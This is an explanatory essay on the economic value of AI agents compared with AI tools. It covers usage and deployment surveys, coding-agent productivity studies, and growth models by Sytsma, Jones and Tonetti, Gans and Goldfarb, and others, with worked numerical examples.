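Businesses that connect their own software to Claude delegate more than people who chat with it. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface (API) was automation, in which the user hands over a task, compared with about 50% of use on its chat website, Claude.ai. Automation here includes work that needs no planning, such as translating letters.

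Use hasn't moved steadily towards automation. On Claude.ai, the share of collaborative conversations rose from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) says that collaboration also increased slightly through the API. PPC Land describes a sharp fall in automation through the API, but attributes it to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows.

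In the June report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

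A better model doesn't explain the whole difference, because a gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models. People who want to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code. They may also edit the blog post afterwards, so a single prompt doesn't show that the result went unchecked.

Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn for tasks typical of the best-paid third of occupations as for tasks typical of the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. This suggests that when work is worth more, users want both more from the AI and more say in the work, though these tasks may simply take longer.

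### What companies call an agent

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems in use or in pilot tests, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployments. Of the 60 systems whose builders reported the number of steps, 68% took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

People had also set most of the sequence in advance. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the agent worked inside a structured workflow. For example, one system that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step, but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment with automatic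 checks.

Among builders who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work, 83% preferred the agent. Measuring added value requires this comparison, but only 39% of teams had a baseline to compare against. The survey also excludes most agents that performed worse than the alternative, because their builders would not have deployed them.

Suppose 100 teams compare an agent with an alternative. Forty prefer the agent and deploy it. The other 60 prefer the alternative, but eight of them deploy the agent anyway. In a survey of the 48 teams that deployed the agent, 83% would say they preferred it, although only 40% of the original 100 did.

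Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own contacts and at events about agents, and they don't present their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and companies that sell AI, including Amazon and Google, helped fund the research. The researchers collected their data between April and November 2025, so newer agents may take more steps on their own.

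### More agents, but no more firms reporting profits

The consultancy McKinsey asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 how their organisations use AI. It defined agents as AI systems, built on foundation models, that can plan several steps of a workflow and carry them out by themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

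Agent use within any one function is much lower, at 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Chatbots remain the most widely scaled AI product, at 47% of respondents, compared with about 20% for coding agents.

Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The question covers all AI, so it doesn't measure what agents contributed. It also misses growth at firms that already benefited, since a firm whose gain rose from $1 million to $10 million would answer yes both times. But the share reporting gains of at least 5% of operating profit also stayed at about 6%.

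Profits can also stay flat while AI creates value. If every insurer halves the cost of handling claims and competition forces them to lower premiums, customers get the benefit.

The firms with large gains were 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling non-coding agents. Nearly three quarters of them had also fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others, so their success may come from better management. The group also contains only 92 respondents.

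About 32% of respondents also said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because coding agents let them build it themselves. This answer is more useful than the previous one for measuring added value, because the product they would have bought has a known price. If it costs $50,000 a year, and a replacement costs $20,000 a year to build and maintain, the agent adds $30,000 a year. But respondents didn't report these amounts, and firms may underestimate the cost of maintenance.

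Neither McKinsey's study nor Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is independent evidence that reorganising a company causes the gains from AI. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits when executives believe that AI pays off only after a company reorganises. *Working with AI* reaches a similar conclusion from interviews at 58 companies, all of which use Claude.

### More code, but no more downloads

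Coding agents offer the easiest way to see whether more activity produces something people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI with similar ones and compared changes in their work. They measured activity by counting commits, the batches of changes that developers save.

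Developers made 40% more commits with autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code. The total increase reached 140% when they also had agents that work with them interactively, and 180% when autonomous agents were added. Interactive agents thus raised commits by about 71% over autocomplete alone (2.4 ÷ 1.4), and autonomous agents raised them by only another 17% (2.8 ÷ 2.4). Most of the increase in commits from agents came while a person was still closely involved.

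Developers produced more work, but much less of the increase reached users. MIT Sloan reports that developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports a wider gap, with 741% more code and 20% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally and each starts at 1, output is:

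*Output = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>*

Here *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 is −3. Raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited AI would increase it by only 26%. If people also put in 20% more effort, output rises by 47%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the calculation shows how a large rise in activity can produce a small rise in finished work. Review is one of the human steps, and the company that doubled its output ran short of review capacity.

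Commits are also easy to inflate, because a developer can save the same change in one batch or in five. Agent hours have a similar weakness, because an hour of an agent's time may achieve very little. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked in August. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, commits per engineer at Anthropic rose 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, while deals per salesperson rose 1.7-fold and invoices processed per employee rose 1.4-fold. The comparison is rough because engineers and salespeople do different work, but a signed deal is closer to what the company wants than a commit.

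But downloads can understate the value of code. A new app may improve on the one it replaces without increasing total use, and a firm's internal software never appears in an app store. Anthropic's interviewees described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, of which 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced software the firm used to buy, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*.

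### Why firms keep buying agents

Coding agents may sell well because their work is easy to check. Pan and colleagues found coding to be a rare case in which software can quickly test the result. In insurance, an agent's mistake may not surface until months later, as a financial loss. Ease of checking explains the heavy spending on coding better than it explains agents' spread to other work. Firms in McKinsey's survey were about as likely to scale agents in knowledge management, where few results can be tested automatically, as in software engineering. Outside coding, many firms have a person check the result.

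Buyers may also be paying for what they expect agents to become. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Still, 39% now expect one in the coming year, and 60% expect their organisations to spend more on AI. Repeat purchases suggest that expectations don't explain all of this spending, but buyers can misjudge how much they gain. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

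Sales of "agents" also don't measure what planning is worth, because the label covers too many kinds of products. The system that prepares insurance requests is called an agent by its builders, even though it follows a fixed sequence. In a McKinsey survey, 10% of respondents said they were scaling agents in software engineering, but about 20% said they were scaling "software coding agents". An agent can also take an afternoon to write an invoice program that then runs for years without planning. The firm pays for the agent once, but most of the value comes from the program.

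## Estimates of economy-wide gains with tools and with agents

Economists use models to turn assumptions about AI into estimates of output and growth across the economy. Adding up each firm's savings, such as the programmers' time saved by a coding agent, wouldn't be enough, because wages, prices and the pace of research would change if every firm used agents. The estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to growth without limit. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can replace people in every task or whether people will always be needed for some.

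### A model built for this comparison

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World" with an "Agent World" for the research organisation RAND. In the tool economy, AI only helps people. In the agent economy, AI workers can do everything people do, and society can add more of them by building more computers. The formulas for output are:

*Tools: Y = K<sup>α</sup>(AL)<sup>1−α</sup>*

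*Agents: Y = K<sup>α</sup>[A(L + ωN)]<sup>1−α</sup>*

*Y* is output, *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers, and α is capital's share of income. *N* is the number of AI workers, which grows with the stock of computers, and ω is the number of people whose work each AI worker can do.

Suppose α is one third and the economy adds one AI worker for every two human workers, each as productive as a human, so labour rises by 50%. If capital and technology stay the same, output rises by a factor of 1.5<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 31%. Output rises by less than labour because more workers share the same machines and buildings.

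AI also speeds up research, which raises *A*. A researcher with AI tools produces 1.1 to 1.9 times as many ideas as one without. An AI researcher produces as many ideas as 1 to 20 people, and the number of AI researchers can grow much faster than the population. In both economies, new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

Most of these values are unknown, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. For example, the computing power that one AI worker needs varied by a factor of 1,000.

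| | No AI | Tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Growth averaged 3.8 percentage points a year higher with agents than with tools, and the median difference was 2.6 points. By 2045 the agent economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy, although the report also describes it as "three times" and "nearly four times" larger. A few extreme simulations, some with output several orders of magnitude higher, raise this average. The median growth rates compound to a ratio of about 1.7 over the 20 years, which is a better guide to a typical simulation.

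The tool economy grew faster in about 2% of simulations, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those simulations, AI workers were inefficient and computers were scarce. The gap depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing could run and how much of its income society invested in computing.

Economies in which AI made up at least 90% of researchers had the largest gains. By 2045, their annual growth rate was more than 15 percentage points higher than the tool economy's. Economies in which AI made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little.

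Sytsma also calculated that the safety of a tool economy would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the output lost by 2045. The lower figure is for a very risk-averse society, which gives little weight to the few simulations in which agents make it extremely rich. For a society that values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 times annual GDP, giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile if it made the catastrophe at least 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points less likely. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the safety would have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

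Sytsma also estimates that if AI workers could multiply themselves a year sooner, the gain would be worth about 60% of annual GDP, which suggests a strong incentive to hurry. But roughly a third of that is ordinary growth, because his method moves all later output forward by a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same method gives about 20% for an economy that grows at 2% a year without any AI workers.

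### How much of the gap comes from the assumptions

Sytsma calls the agents' lead "unsurprising" because he defines the tool economy as one limited by population growth. He presents the two economies as the extremes of the range of possible outcomes and warns against reading them as forecasts.

His tool economy benefits less from AI than the real economy already does. Its tools make researchers more productive, but researchers are only about 0.5% of the population. The tools don't directly help accountants, drivers or nurses, and no narrow system takes over a task such as the second reading of a breast scan. This helps explain why tools add only 3% to output by 2045. If the tools also made every worker 25% more productive, that alone would raise output by about 16%, even with no extra capital.

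Sytsma makes very favourable assumptions about agents: that each AI worker is at least as productive as a person and a perfect substitute for one, that developers have solved the problem of keeping AI aligned with human interests, and that displaced workers move smoothly into other activities. Sytsma acknowledges that studies of existing AI suggest it complements human labour, and that growth with agents would probably be much lower if this remained true.

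Unlike the AI in the tool economy, the AI in the agent economy can plan, do any job, work without supervision and multiply. The 3.8-point gap therefore doesn't measure the value of planning alone. An economy with supervised agents or good fixed workflows would fall somewhere in between.

On GDPval, reviewing work took experts about 27% as long as doing it, so someone who only reviewed could approve the work of about 3.7 people. If all work were like this and every attempt were good enough, supervised agents could multiply the economy's labour by 3.7. As a rough estimate, with α at one third and the same capital and technology, output would rise to about 2.4 times its original level.

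That would be an enormous gain, but it could happen only once. Any further agents would have nobody to check their work, so growth would again depend on population, better technology or faster reviewing. The fastest growth in Sytsma's model therefore requires unsupervised agents.

### When some tasks still need people

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes instead that every task is essential, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. It calls such tasks "weak links". For example, a building firm that gets perfect plans instantly and for free still has to wait for somebody to lay the bricks.

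When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. If tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of:

*[1 / (1 − s)]<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>*

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1. If AI does 90% of the work without limit and people still do the other 10%, output rises at most tenfold, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives. The result is very sensitive to σ:

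| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Unlimited work in 90% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01× | 1.19× | 2.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.02× | 1.5× | 10× |
| 0.75 | 1.06× | 3.4× | 1,000× |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, AI that did all the work a person could do remotely on a computer would raise GDP by less than a fifth, even if it worked infinitely fast.

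These estimates assume that nothing else changes, so they may understate the gains. In the tenfold example, the people whose tasks AI takes over do no other work. If they all moved to the remaining 10% of tasks and did them equally well, each of those tasks would get ten times as much labour, and output would rise 100-fold. In the cognitive-work example with σ at 0.3, moving the displaced half of the workforce into the remaining human work would raise the gain from 19% to about 48%. But retraining millions of office workers as nurses and electricians would take many years, so the smaller figures may be closer to the immediate effect.

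Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ mainly on studies of how easily machines substitute for workers. They also cite the fall in computers' share of US business income, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If extra computing were a good substitute for everything else, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

The model counts a combine harvester and an AI manager in the same way, since it only asks whether a machine or a person does each task. Planning adds value in such a model if it lets machines do tasks that would otherwise need people. Suppose σ is 0.5, narrow systems can do 60% of tasks, agents can do another 30%, and neither can do the other's tasks. Each does its own tasks without limit, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks:

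| Who does the work | Output |
|---|---|
| People only | 1 |
| People and agents | 1.4 |
| People and narrow systems | 2.5 |
| People, narrow systems and agents | 10 |

All the AI together raises output by 9. The economy would lose 7.5 of that gain, or 83%, without agents, and 8.6, or 95%, without narrow systems. The strong claim that most of AI's value requires agents would therefore be true, but most of the value would require narrow systems too. When tasks are complements, dividing AI's value between agents and everything else may make no sense.

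### When one bad step spoils the result

Tasks within a single job can also depend on one another. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a programmer whose code only partially works. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model such jobs by multiplying the qualities of the tasks together, and assume that when a machine takes over some tasks, workers can spend more time on the rest.

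Suppose a job has three tasks and a worker does each at 80% quality. The quality of the whole job is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If a machine does one task perfectly, the job's quality rises to 64%. If the worker then uses the spare time to raise the other two tasks to 90%, it rises to 81%. More than half of the improvement comes from the worker's extra attention.

A less reliable machine can make the result worse. If it does its task at only 50% quality, the total falls to 41%, even though the worker puts extra effort into the other two tasks. An agent that can do one more step of a job therefore adds value only if it does that step well enough or someone corrects its work.

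Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so a firm may have to automate several at once to benefit. They also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Forecasts that simply average how much of each job AI can do will therefore overstate how many workers it displaces.

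### Slow gains now and explosive growth later

Weak links slow growth but don't rule out an explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation helps people to produce new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. How quickly this process speeds up depends largely on how fast machines improve:

- In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as Jones and Tonetti estimate they have in US private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
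- In the other version, the gap is 9.5 points, their estimate for the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

No real economy can have infinite income, so the second result mostly means that the model stops being realistic before then. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

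The historical estimates behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to the importance economists give to weak links. Some optimists disagree more about the timing of automation. In a personal blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they expect automation earlier than Jones and Tonetti do.

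However, the last human tasks may take a long time to automate. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of essential tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that improve as they gather data, and find that progress on the last tasks is always slow, even if machines eventually do everything. For example, if the human share of tasks halves each time the number of years doubles, it might be 10% after ten years, 5% after 20 and still 2.5% after 40. Their model can also generate explosive growth, so a decade of modest gains would be weak evidence against larger gains later.

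### Why some estimates are so small

Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. In reply, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, 0.1 points a year adds up to about 1% and 0.7 points to about 7%.

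Estimates of this kind multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average saving. If AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 5% of GDP by 15%, productivity rises by about 0.75%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. If it cuts the cost of tasks that make up 20% of GDP by 40%, the gain is about 8%, or 0.8 points a year. A small estimate therefore depends on AI affecting few tasks within the decade, saving little on each, or both. Acemoglu made his small estimate before coding agents became widespread, and agents could increase both the share of the economy affected and the average saving, though the saving has to be net of the cost of reviewing their work and of their errors.

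Sytsma notes that the extra growth in his tool economy, 0.2 percentage points a year, is close to Acemoglu's estimate. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, because the gain in Sytsma's model comes from faster research, while Acemoglu's comes from doing existing tasks more cheaply.

### Higher output and who receives it

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs compare AI tools and agents in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, less knowledgeable people handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to more knowledgeable colleagues. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only advise a person. They find that autonomous AI leads to higher output but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, whereas non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

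The result for output is similar to Branwen's argument that an agent can do everything a tool can do and more. Some people might still prefer tools because of the result for income. Suppose an economy produces 130 with tools and workers receive 65% of it, while with agents it produces 200 and workers receive 40%. Agents raise output by more than half, but workers' income falls from 84.5 to 80.

Faster growth doesn't guarantee higher wages. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, growth can explode while wages stagnate in the long run. Sytsma's estimates leave out how society divides the extra income.

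### Data that could settle the disagreement

The models treat the main point of disagreement as an assumption. Anthropic, for example, has published a model of the economy up to 2030 in which users set how far AI replaces workers and how far it assists them. It attaches no probabilities to the resulting scenarios. Choosing between such settings requires evidence from outside the models:

| Estimate | Assumption that matters most | Data that could test it |
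|---|---|---|
| Sytsma's 3.8 points | AI workers fully replace people and need no checking | Whether firms' finished output keeps rising when they add agents but no staff |
| Jones and Tonetti's slow growth | Scarce human tasks hold back total output | Whether computing's share of income keeps falling as computing gets cheaper |
| Gans and Goldfarb's rising labour income | People improve the remaining tasks when a machine takes over some | Quality and pay in partly automated jobs |
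| Acemoglu's 0.1 points | AI affects few tasks and saves little on each | The share of work firms give to AI, and the saving after review and errors |

Software offers some early evidence on the first assumption. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 for coding is much closer to Jones and Tonetti's value than to the perfect substitution in Sytsma's model. The estimate covers only one industry, and it could rise if agents learn to do the testing, coordination and release work that people still do.

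Computing's share of income is harder to interpret. If the price of computing halves and firms buy 50% more of it, their spending falls by a quarter, as the weak-links view predicts. If they buy three times as much, their spending rises by half. But they might buy more because AI is a good substitute for people in general, or because it can now do a few new tasks while people remain essential for the rest. To distinguish between these explanations, economists would need records of whether people or AI do each task.

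Even those records wouldn't isolate the value of planning. Large firms could estimate it directly by randomly assigning some teams an agent and others the same AI model in a chat assistant or a fixed workflow. If the agent teams finished 10% more acceptable work for the same total cost, economists could use that figure instead of assuming how much the agent adds.
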